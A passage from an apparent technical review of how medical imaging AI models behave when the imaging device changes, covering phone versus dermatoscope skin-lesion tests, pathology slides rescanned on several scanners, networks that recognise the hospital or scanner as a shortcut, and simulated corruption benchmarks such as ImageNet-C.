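Studies that test phones and dermatoscopes separately are weak evidence about the effect of switching between them. Miller, Rosic and colleagues (2024) reviewed commercial systems in *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* and found that phone apps detected 80.0% to 92.8% of melanomas, while bedside systems detected 16.4% to 100%. These ranges don't show that phones are safer, because only three studies covered apps, one of them had just five melanomas, and the patients differed across studies.

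In *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking* (Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, 2024), clinicians at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic photographed the same lesions with an Apple phone or tablet from 30 cm and 15 cm, then through a dermatoscope. The main analysis covered 1,046 lesions with a biopsy result.

DeepDerm, a model trained on both kinds of image, detected 17% of malignant lesions in phone photographs taken at 30 cm, 30% in those taken at 15 cm and 37% in images taken through the dermatoscope. Moving the phone closer improved sensitivity more than switching to the dermatoscope did. Specificity fell slightly with the dermatoscope, so part of its gain in sensitivity may come from generally higher scores, as in mammography, rather than better ranking of malignant lesions above benign ones. DeepDerm missed most malignant lesions even in dermoscopic images, so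 the phone can't be the main reason for its poor results.

The dermatoscope did not help every model. ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, did worse on dermoscopic images than on phone pictures, probably because it had not learned to interpret the extra detail.

A third model, ADAE, shows how a threshold can fail even when the type of instrument stays the same. Its developers designed it for dermoscopic images and set its threshold to catch at least 95% of melanomas. On the MIDAS dermoscopic images it caught 96.9%, but its specificity was only 13.1%. Its AUC was 0.82, not far below the 0.857 of an earlier study. Many of the lesions were of kinds that ADAE was not meant to assess, but they explain only a small part of the false alarms, because leaving out everything except moles and related growths raised specificity only to 17.0%.

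### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test of a newer model, PanDerm, on 1,117 cases, each with an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. PanDerm is a foundation model, meaning it was trained on a broad range of images and then adapted to particular tasks. A version given only the dermoscopic images chose the correct one of nine diagnostic categories in 72.2% of cases. A version also given the photographs and patient information was correct in 66.3%, and the most experienced dermatologists were correct in 74.2%.

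The version with the additional photographs scored lower, but the two versions were different models, so the photographs may not have caused the difference. Neither version worked from photographs alone, as a phone app would have to.

In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-category model on two collections of mostly dermoscopic images and tested it on Brazilian smartphone photographs. Their main measure was macro-F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct and weights each category equally. It fell from 74.3% to 54.9%. The AUC was less affected, but calibration worsened.

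The 19-point fall in F1 can't be attributed to the phone alone, because the patients and the frequency of each disease also changed, and F1 depends on disease frequency. Shakir and colleagues trained the model with five random seeds, and the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1.4 points on familiar images to 2.6 on the phone photographs. Underspecification would produce such an increase, but with only five seeds it could easily be chance.

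*MILK10k* (2025) is a larger paired collection, with a close-up photograph and a dermoscopic image of each of 5,240 lesions. Researchers have mostly used it to build models that take both images as input. *DVM-SLC* (2026) builds such a model and also tests it on simulated corruptions, while *PRISM* (2026) combines the images with other patient data. These models may help a clinic that owns a dermatoscope, but their accuracy on combined inputs doesn't show how well a classifier would perform when only a phone is available.

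Pairs can also help in training. *MIFR* (2026) used them to teach a model to extract similar features from both kinds of picture. The model's AUC on the Brazilian smartphone photographs was more than 7.8% higher than a basic model's. The method needs paired training images, which are scarce.

Testers who use MILK10k to measure the gap between the two kinds of image need to check for overlap with the model's training data. Some of the dermoscopic images were already in the ISIC Archive, a public collection that many developers train on. A model might do better on those images partly because it was trained on them, which would exaggerate the advantage of the dermatoscope. The dataset lists the earlier identifiers, so testers can remove the affected lesions.

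## Pathology slides scanned on several scanners

A pathology slide is a very thin slice of tissue, stained, usually with a purple and a pink dye (haematoxylin and eosin), and sealed under glass. A slide scanner photographs it at high magnification. Scanning doesn't damage the slide, so researchers can scan the same one on several scanners. The tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so any change in a model's output comes from the scanner or from ordinary variation between scans. This avoids most of the differences in angle, focus and lighting that can occur between photographs of the same mole taken with different cameras.

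Earlier tests lacked this control. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, trained networks to find dividing cells in 200 breast tumours, using images from four scanners. The average F1 score, which falls with both missed cells and false detections, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. Each slide was scanned only once, so networks trained on different scanners also learned from different tumours. The difference in tumours is unlikely to explain such a large fall, but rescanning the same slides would have ruled it out.

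### SCORPION: comparing a model with itself

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners: two Leica models and one each from Roche, 3DHistech and Philips. They aligned the images and cut out ten regions per slide, each 0.8 mm across. This gave 480 tissue samples and 2,400 matching image patches.

When the researchers plotted the patches' colour statistics without regard to the pairs, the scanners overlapped heavily. Subtracting the values for the same tissue on one of the Leica scanners clearly separated nearly all the scanners.

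To measure consistency, Ryu and colleagues had each network outline cancer and the supporting tissue around it in every patch. They calculated the Dice score between its outlines of the same tissue on two scanners. Five scanners make ten pairs, so each network has ten scores. They report the average and the minimum. The minimum shows how much the outlines could differ, at worst, depending on which scanner a patient's hospital used.

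They trained the networks on a separate collection scanned on only two of the five scanners and measured accuracy against human-drawn outlines in that collection.

| Training method | Agreement, average | Agreement, worst pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 0.849 | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Random colour changes | 0.868 | 0.787 | 0.805 |
| Random colour changes and consistency penalty | 0.896 | 0.839 | 0.813 |
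| Style swapping | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.803 |
| Style swapping and consistency penalty | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.821 |

All the networks, including the one in the first row, trained on blurred and noisy copies of the images. Blur and noise alone therefore did not make the outlines consistent. Style swapping, which gives one training image the broad colour and shading of another, helped more. The consistency penalty raises the training loss when the network outlines an image and its altered copy differently, and it needs no paired scans.

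As with repeat photographs of moles, agreement does not show that the results are right. SCORPION has no expert outlines, so when a model gives different results on images from two scanners, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. Ryu and colleagues also found that strengthening the consistency penalty kept raising agreement but lowered accuracy beyond a certain point. A network can satisfy the penalty by giving the same answer for every image.

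### Fourteen pretrained models on five scanners

Much recent pathology software uses a foundation model pretrained on thousands or millions of slides. The model converts each small tile of a slide into a list of numbers called features. Developers usually leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier on its features, so if the scanner changes the features, it can affect every classifier trained on them.

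In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared 13 pathology models and one network trained on everyday photographs. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, on five scanners: two Grundium models, a Philips and two Hamamatsu units of the same model. The Hamamatsu pair served as a control for differences unrelated to make or model.

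For each network, the researchers trained classifiers on a separate public collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three markers that guide treatment (the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2). They repeated the training ten times with different random splits, then tested every classifier on all five scans of each Stockholm slide.

AUC was mostly similar across scanners. The clearest exception was tumour grade, on which most models did worse with the Grundium Ocus20, the only scanner limited to half the others' magnification. The more recent models had AUCs similar to each other's, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

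Their classifications were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five raters and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for HER2 with the model Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for the oestrogen receptor with CONCHv1.5. If a classifier labelled half of all slides positive on each scanner, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that its results matched between two scanners for 70% of slides, and a kappa of 0.85 would mean 92.5%. Rescanning can therefore distinguish models with similar AUCs, although these models differ in design and training data as well as in random seed.

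The features also depended on the scanner. For each Ocus20 scan, the researchers found the Philips scan with the most similar features. The two scans showed the same physical slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2. Between the two Hamamatsu units, the matches were correct almost every time with every model.

Predicted probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, even where the ranking of patients held, as in breast screening. Every scanner was given the same slides, so the true share of high-grade tumours was the same on each. A model whose average predicted probability differs between two scanners must therefore be miscalibrated on at least one of them.

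Larger and newer models were not reliably more consistent across scanners. UNI2-h did not consistently improve on the smaller UNI. Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million slides, was at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow, which was trained on 1.5 million. CTransPath, a much smaller model from 2022, was among the most consistent on four of the five tasks. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate the larger H-Optimus-0, gave more consistent classifications than that model, but its probabilities still shifted between scanners.

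CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on captioned images, many from published papers, were the steadiest models overall. Thiringer and colleagues suspect that the variety of these images helped, but they could not separate its effect from that of the captions. Neither model was among the best at the prediction tasks. The 14 networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of size, but it shows that choosing the largest model does not protect against differences between scanners.

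The network trained on everyday photographs had a low AUC on HER2 but fairly high agreement between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues attribute this agreement partly to chance, because only 8.8% of the tumours were positive and a model that nearly always predicts "negative" will give mostly matching results. But kappa is designed to discount chance agreement, so the network probably also flagged many of the same slides on every scanner, often incorrectly.

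### Is the difference a constant offset?

The public dataset PLISM varies the stain as well as the scanner. It contains sections from a block of 46 human tissue types, stained with 13 versions of the usual two-dye method and scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 slide images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains that comparisons between scanners use the same physical section, but each stain needs its own section, and neighbouring sections don't contain exactly the same cells.

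The same paper tested whether seven foundation models could find a tile's match among 256 candidates. They chose correctly 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when the stain differed. Some of the extra difficulty with different stains must come from the different cells.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, used PLISM to examine how scanners affect features. They plotted the features that H-Optimus-0 produced on each scanner for 225 colorectal cancer tiles with a single stain. The points formed a cloud of similar shape for each scanner but in a different position, as if each scanner had added a fixed amount to every tile's features.

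A constant offset would explain why the AUC can hold while the probabilities shift. Suppose a slide's features are z on one scanner and z + b on another, where b is the same for every slide. A simple classifier that multiplies the features by weights w and adds a constant c then gives

w·(z + b) + c = (w·z + c) + w·b.

Every slide's score changes by the same amount, w·b, just as every woman's score did in the mammography example. The classifiers in the Stockholm study also computed a weight for each tile, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

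Subtracting the offset would make the scanners match only if they differed in no other way. Filiot and colleagues' plot is limited evidence on whether they do, because it reduces 1,536 features per tile to two dimensions and covers one model and one stain. From further tests, they conclude that corrections of this kind remove only part of the difference.

Hou and Huang (2026) measured this on SCORPION with two other models in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. They estimated each scanner's average shift from training slides and subtracted it from the features of new slides. The average distance between features of the same tissue on different scanners fell to 61% of its original value for one model and 79% for the other. When they left the scanner out of training, they subtracted the average shift of the remaining scanners instead, and the distance fell only to 85% and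 90%. Part of a scanner's effect is therefore a consistent offset, but much of it varies from one piece of tissue to the next.

### Correcting for the scanner: ScanGen

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, developed a correction that can adapt to the tissue, and tested it on predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer. Doctors look for these mutations because some drugs work mainly against tumours that have them. The researchers scanned 323 specimens with known mutation status on six scanners. They used 54 specimens to train the correction, called ScanGen, 45 to tune it and 224 to test it. The mutation classifier learned from 1,144 public slides. The method works as follows:

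1. A foundation model, which stays unchanged, converts the tiles of each slide into features.
2. A small added network, h, converts these into a shorter list of features.
3. Training pulls together the new features of one specimen scanned on two scanners, and pushes apart those of two specimens scanned on the same scanner.
4. At the same time, a classifier learns to predict the mutation from the new features, which keeps h from discarding the information it needs.
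5. In use, a hospital needs only one scan of each slide, which passes through the foundation model, h and the classifier.

For specimens m and n and scanners 1 and 2, the penalty in step 3 is

(1 - α) × d(h(m₁), h(m₂))² + α × max(0, r - d(h(m₁), h(n₁)))²,

where d is a distance that is 0 for features pointing in the same direction, r is the distance beyond which two specimens are far enough apart, and α balances the two parts.

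The second part of the penalty prevents the model from making the scanners agree by giving every slide identical features. Suppose α = 0.2, r = 1, two scans of one specimen are 0.4 apart, and two different specimens are 0.3 apart. The penalty is then 0.226. Identical features would reduce it only to 0.2, while bringing the two scans to 0.1 apart and moving the two specimens to 0.7 apart would reduce it to 0.026.

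Carloni and colleagues measured how much the classifier's raw scores for each specimen disagreed across scanners. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the absolute value of their mean, and averaged it over specimens.

| Foundation model | AUC without ScanGen | AUC with | Variation without | Variation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
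| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

Variation fell for all five models, by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for Prov-GigaPath. The AUC rose slightly each time, though gains of 0.01 to 0.03 on 224 specimens could be partly due to chance. With H-Optimus-0 and a different way of combining the tiles, the AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.828.

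The remaining variation is hard to translate into clinical terms. Raw scores can be positive or negative, with zero corresponding to a probability of 50%, so dividing by the mean inflates the variation for uncertain cases. Scores of 2.0 and 2.4 give a coefficient of variation of 0.09, while 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.67, although both pairs differ by 0.4. The coefficient doesn't measure how many patients would get a different answer on another scanner.

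The main results come from the same six scanners that ScanGen had trained on, so a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner should expect less benefit than the table shows. When ScanGen trained on only three of the six, variation across all six fell by 27%. Diverse combinations helped most, and the two Leica models were the pair that appeared most often in the worst ones.

Training a model on a scanner's images may not make it work as well on that scanner as on others. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), all the networks outlined tumours worst on images from the CS2 scanner, even though they had trained on images from it. Some scanners may produce images that are less useful for the task.

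Newer methods adjust the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, which applies the same pulling and pushing to matched PLISM tiles. On two scanners and three stains left out of training, it raised correct matches to over 99% between scanners and to 88–93% between stains. The tissue was the same as in training, so this was not a test on new patients.

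SPECTRA also improved scores on PathoROB, a benchmark of hospital signatures from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). However, average calibration error rose in four of the seven models, and on one set of cancer images, classification got worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The developers could not tell whether the models had lost a shortcut or useful biological information. Features that match better across scanners do not guarantee trustworthy probabilities, so a laboratory would still need to check calibration after such a correction.

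### What rescanning leaves out

Rescanning uses the same patients' tissue, already cut and stained, so it can't show the effect of different patients or another laboratory's methods. The Stockholm slides all came from one hospital, and a model that gives consistent results on them could still fail on a rarer tumour or a paler stain.

*Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compared two sites that differed in more than their scanners. Adding even a small share of labelled slides from the new site to the training data quickly improved performance. Unlike paired scans of old slides, these slides can help a model adapt to the new site's staining and patients as well as its scanner.

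Radiologists can't copy the design exactly, because patients are much harder to rescan than slides. The nearest equivalent is to scan the same volunteers on several scanners, as the Amsterdam brain study did with 40 people, although volunteers, unlike slides, shift position between scans.

The other option is a phantom, an object of known size and material that hospitals scan in place of a person, such as the plastic block in the UK mammography audit. Different hospitals can scan the same phantom any number of times, and the scans can reveal that two machines show the same material differently. But most phantoms don't look much like a patient, so a diagnostic model's score on one is weak evidence of whether the model would miss a real cancer.

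## Networks that recognise the scanner or the hospital

Each pathology scanner adds its own nearly constant offset to a model's features, so a classifier built on those features can learn to recognise the scanner. If one scanner's patients are sicker than another's, the classifier can score well by recognising the scanner instead of the disease.

A network's ability to identify a scanner doesn't show that a diagnostic model relies on that information, and relying on it doesn't always cause errors, so the model's reliance and any resulting errors need separate tests.

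| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The features contain device information | A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to identify the device from the model's features | The probe does better than guessing |
| The model uses the information | A matched or rebalanced test set, in which the disease is equally common on every device | The model does worse than on the original test set |
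| Using it causes failures | Performance within each device, at the decision threshold used in practice | The model misses more disease on the device where disease is rarer |

### Identifying where an image came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to identify whether a chest X-ray came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York or a group of hospitals in Indiana. On images held back from training, it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

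One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But removing the markers would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored one manufacturer's images with black and white reversed.

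Networks can recognise the scanner more easily than the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) used 23,602 hip X-rays from 11 scanners in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*. Their classifiers identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and the manufacturer with an AUC of 0.98, but detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

Standard image processing doesn't necessarily remove traces of the scanner. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested this on brain MRI scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, matched by age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners of the same field strength with similar settings. The researchers removed the skull from each image, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the brains and standardized the grey levels. A simple classifier still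 identified the study for 97.0% of people, and for 98.8% when the alignment also stretched the brains to a common size. It also identified the study from maps of grey matter computed from the scans, with 80% to 97% accuracy.

Networks can also infer individual scanner settings. Konz and Mazurowski (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs*, predicted the field strength, pulse timings, scanner model and type of contrast agent from breast images. They suggest using such predictions to check whether a diagnostic model is suitable for a given image, which could help prevent errors.

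A probe can succeed even when the model did not learn the probed information in training, although success is often taken as evidence that it did. Rahbar (2026) shows this in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, which probed a brain MRI foundation model using scans of 546 people from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.95 for identifying the site. With an untrained copy of the network, which had random weights, it scored 0.96. A classifier given only the scan itself, shrunk to 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, scored 0.95 on a subset of the same people. The site information was already in the scans, and the network preserved it. Rahbar recommends running both controls, the untrained network and the shrunken scan, whenever researchers probe such a model.

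Here, "site" includes more than the scanner. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the scores, but the sites could have differed in other ways, such as how much people moved during scanning. Rahbar also left the skull in the images and did not align the heads, so differences in positioning may have helped the classifiers identify the site.

### How a scanner alone can produce a good AUC

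Suppose two scanners each image 1,000 patients. On scanner A, 300 patients (30%) have the disease, and on scanner B, 50 (5%) do. A model ignores the anatomy and gives every patient on A the same high score and every patient on B the same low score.

The AUC compares every diseased patient with every healthy one. There are 350 diseased and 1,650 healthy patients, which makes 577,500 pairs:

- In 285,000 pairs, the diseased patient is on A and the healthy one on B, so the model ranks them correctly.
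- In 35,000 pairs, the diseased patient is on B and the healthy one on A, so the model ranks them wrongly.
- In 257,500 pairs, both patients are on the same scanner. Their scores are tied, and each tie counts as half.

The AUC is therefore

(285,000 + 257,500/2) / 577,500 = 0.72.

On images from either scanner alone, the model gives diseased and healthy patients the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the images from both scanners produces a respectable AUC even though the model has learned nothing about the disease.

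For two scanners with equal numbers of patients and disease frequencies p and q, where p is the larger, the general formula is

AUC = 1/2 + (p - q) / [2(p + q)(2 - p - q)].

When the disease is rare on both scanners, the AUC depends mainly on the ratio of p to q. Frequencies of 9% and 1% give an AUC of 0.71, almost the same as the AUC for 30% and 5%, so a small absolute difference in frequency can create a strong shortcut.

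A model that relies only partly on the shortcut is harder to detect. Suppose its AUC is 0.75 among patients imaged on the same scanner, but it always ranks patients on scanner A above patients on scanner B. Its pooled AUC is 0.83, higher than its AUC on either scanner.

The AUC within each scanner shows this inflation but, as in breast screening, can fail to show the harm caused by using the same threshold for both scanners. If the scanner-only model's threshold lies between its two scores, the model flags everyone scanned on A and nobody scanned on B. Its pooled sensitivity is 86%, but it misses all 50 diseased patients on B.

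### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech and colleagues found a larger imbalance in real data. In their dataset, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. This was partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and partly because Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled using looser criteria for pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia labels with an AUC of 0.861.

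The researchers trained a pneumonia model on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. Reporting only the pooled figure would have made the model look much better than it was at either hospital.

The published figures imply that about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test contained patients from different hospitals, and that in about 98% of those the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai. By a rough calculation, a model that always ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and did as well as the real model within each hospital, would score about 0.93, which matches the real model's 0.931. The pooled result therefore gives no evidence that the model could compare patients from different hospitals by their lungs.

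The shortcut did not obviously harm the joint model's ability to detect pneumonia. Models trained on one hospital's images did about as well as the joint model on that hospital, scoring 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for the NIH. On the Indiana images, which no model had trained on, the joint model scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-hospital models. These differences are uncertain because the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

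To test the shortcut directly, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital. In the table, the AUC from the hospital alone comes from the formula above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model's AUC, pooled test | Model's AUC, Indiana |
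|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced model did worst on the pooled test and best at the new hospitals in Indiana. Choosing a model by its pooled result would have meant picking the one that did worst in Indiana. The uncertainty ranges for the Indiana results overlap, but all four unbalanced models scored lower there than the balanced one, as we would expect if they relied on a harmful shortcut.

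### Matching and rebalancing

Rebalancing a test set makes the disease equally common on every scanner. In the worked example, a tester could keep everyone from scanner A, but from scanner B keep all 50 diseased patients and only 117 of the 950 healthy ones. The disease frequency would then be 30% on both, and the scanner-only model's AUC would fall to 0.5. Matching pairs each diseased patient with a healthy one from the same scanner who is also similar in other ways, such as age and department.

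Badgeley and colleagues tested their fracture model on 207 X-rays with fractures and a similar number without. When they chose the X-rays without fractures at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching the two groups by age and sex made little difference (0.76). Matching them by body mass index, pain and recent falls as well lowered the AUC to 0.67. When they also matched the hospital variables, including the scanner and department, it fell to about 0.52, no better than chance.

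The model's errors help explain this. At almost the same threshold, sensitivity was about 75% on both the random and the fully matched sets, but specificity fell from 77% to 37%. In the matched set, the model wrongly flagged most of the healthy hips, which came from circumstances similar to those of the fractures.

The researchers matched the hospital variables together, so the result doesn't show how much the scanner alone contributed. The model was also fairly weak. It applied a simple classifier to features from a network trained on everyday photographs, so it may have learned little about fractures.

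Badgeley and colleagues then repeated the test on a stronger fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the matched sets. The researchers had fewer recorded variables to match, so some unrecorded differences may have remained. But recognising the scanner could add little to the accuracy of a model that already detects fractures this well.

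Glocker and colleagues changed both the training and test data when they trained classifiers to predict a person's sex from the two matched brain studies. With equal numbers of men and women from each study, accuracy was 82.6%, close to the 81.4% and 84.5% they obtained within single studies. When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, accuracy rose to 94.6%. The classifier could identify the study in both cases, but this inflated accuracy only when the study predicted sex.

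Balancing the data doesn't prepare a model for a new scanner, however. Glocker and colleagues stretched the brain images to a common size, then trained a classifier on one study and tested it on the other. It was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a classifier trained on the second study's own images. The first classifier's training images all came from one scanner, so it could not have learned to use the scanner as a shortcut. It was less accurate because the second study's images looked different from those it was trained on.

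### Hospital signatures in pathology

Images of pathology slides reflect how a laboratory cuts and stains tissue as well as which scanner it uses. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83.0% of the time.

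They also looked for signs that the centre caused errors, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the training patches with the most similar features. For two cancers with images from all five centres, they examined the neighbours that had led to wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With features from Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

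*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* extended this work to 20 foundation models. Its benchmark, PathoROB, contains patches from 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that helped to develop the benchmark, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy.

PathoROB measures whether a patch's features depend more on its biology or its hospital. For each patch, it finds the patches with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour:

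- SO, the neighbours of the same biological class from other hospitals
- OS, the neighbours of other classes from the same hospital

The robustness index is SO / (SO + OS), where SO is the number of neighbours that match only on class and OS is the number that match only on hospital. It leaves out neighbours that match on both or neither, because they don't show whether class or hospital matters more. If SO is 60 and OS is 40, the index is 0.6. A score of 1 means that no patch has a neighbour from the same hospital but a different tissue class.

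*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 and that models trained on more data tended to score higher. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a newer measure and finds that it ranks 20 models similarly across three benchmarks.

A good PathoROB score doesn't guarantee consistency across scanners. Virchow2 scores higher than the older Virchow, but it was no more consistent across scanners in the Stockholm study. PathoROB tests the combined effect of staining, scanning and other differences between hospitals, so a model could score higher by becoming less sensitive to staining, even if it remained just as sensitive to the scanner.

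Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's features for one of the benchmark's datasets, which contains lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their images formed a single cluster. The other two used different scanners, and each hospital's images formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the scanner caused much of the hospital signature, although five hospitals are too few to rule out coincidence. Phikon-v2's robustness index on this dataset was only 0.019.

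After fine-tuning, the features grouped by tissue instead of by hospital, even though the fine-tuning used no images from any of the five hospitals. Other researchers can't yet reproduce this result. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that, as of September 2026, the preprint did not describe the fine-tuning method.

### When a recognisable scanner causes harm

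Much of the evidence so far supports the objection to these benchmarks that a model can encode information about the scanner without performing worse. The matched brain study and the Adelaide fracture model are examples. In pathology, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were robust to these changes, particularly when training included a few slides with varied stains. The mostly stable AUCs in the Stockholm study also support the objection.

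Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested when information about the centre becomes harmful. They trained classifiers on features that six foundation models extracted from slides from two centres. The link between centre and diagnosis in the training set ranged from none to complete, where each diagnosis came from only one centre. The number of training slides stayed the same, and centre and diagnosis were never linked in the test set, so a drop in accuracy would indicate that the classifier was relying on the centre.

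Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, across four sets of skin, breast and lung cancer slides. But the amount of centre information in a model's features did not reliably predict its accuracy. KEEP was one of the two models whose features revealed the least about the centre. Averaged over all strengths of the link, its balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50%) was 85.7% for classifying breast tumours. On a lymph node dataset it was 54.8%, the lowest of the six models with the same method of combining patches. Some of that weakness may be unrelated to the centre, because the average includes accuracy when there was no link.

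*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. This model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary model, which is further evidence that shortcuts do harm. The direction of the beam isn't a property of the device, but it can act as a shortcut in the same way.

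One argument for the shortcut is that the scanner sometimes carries real medical information. If an intensive care unit has its own X-ray machine, patients scanned on it are more likely to be ill. In the worked example, suppose an image shows a sign that is five times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. The correct probability of disease is 68% on scanner A, where 30% of patients have the disease, and 21% on scanner B, where 5% do. A model that takes the scanner into account is therefore better calibrated than one that ignores it, as long as the mix of patients on each scanner stays the same.

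When the hospital moves scanner B into the department that used scanner A, the model underestimates risk. Patients with the same sign now have a 68% chance of disease, but the model still estimates 21%. Doctors may also count a patient's department twice, because they already know it and can't see that the model's score includes it. If a department's disease frequency is useful, developers can supply it as a separate input that the hospital can inspect and update.

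Removing the device information from the features is less reliable. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a common correction that removes differences between centres in average and spread, and it lowered their overall score in 34 of 48 comparisons. When diagnosis and centre are closely linked, correcting for the centre can easily remove signs of the disease as well. Rahbar found that removing the site signal from brain MRI features did no harm when the model predicted a single label, but made it worse at outlining brain structures.

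## Simulated blur, noise, contrast and compression in benchmarks such as MedMNIST-C

Probes, matched test sets and rescanned slides all require images from at least two devices. A developer who has images from only one can alter them digitally instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, whose design later tests of this kind followed, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions at five severity levels each to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which produced 75 corrupted versions of the set. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

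Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions used for testing, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four other corruptions for developers to use while tuning a model.

### Computing the corruptions

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the table, x is the value of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formulas are the usual ones, though the exact code differs between benchmarks.

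| Corruption | New pixel value | Stronger when |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | x + σε | σ is larger |
| Speckle noise | x + xσε, so bright pixels change more | σ is larger |
| Shot noise | A random photon count with mean λx, divided by λ | λ is smaller |
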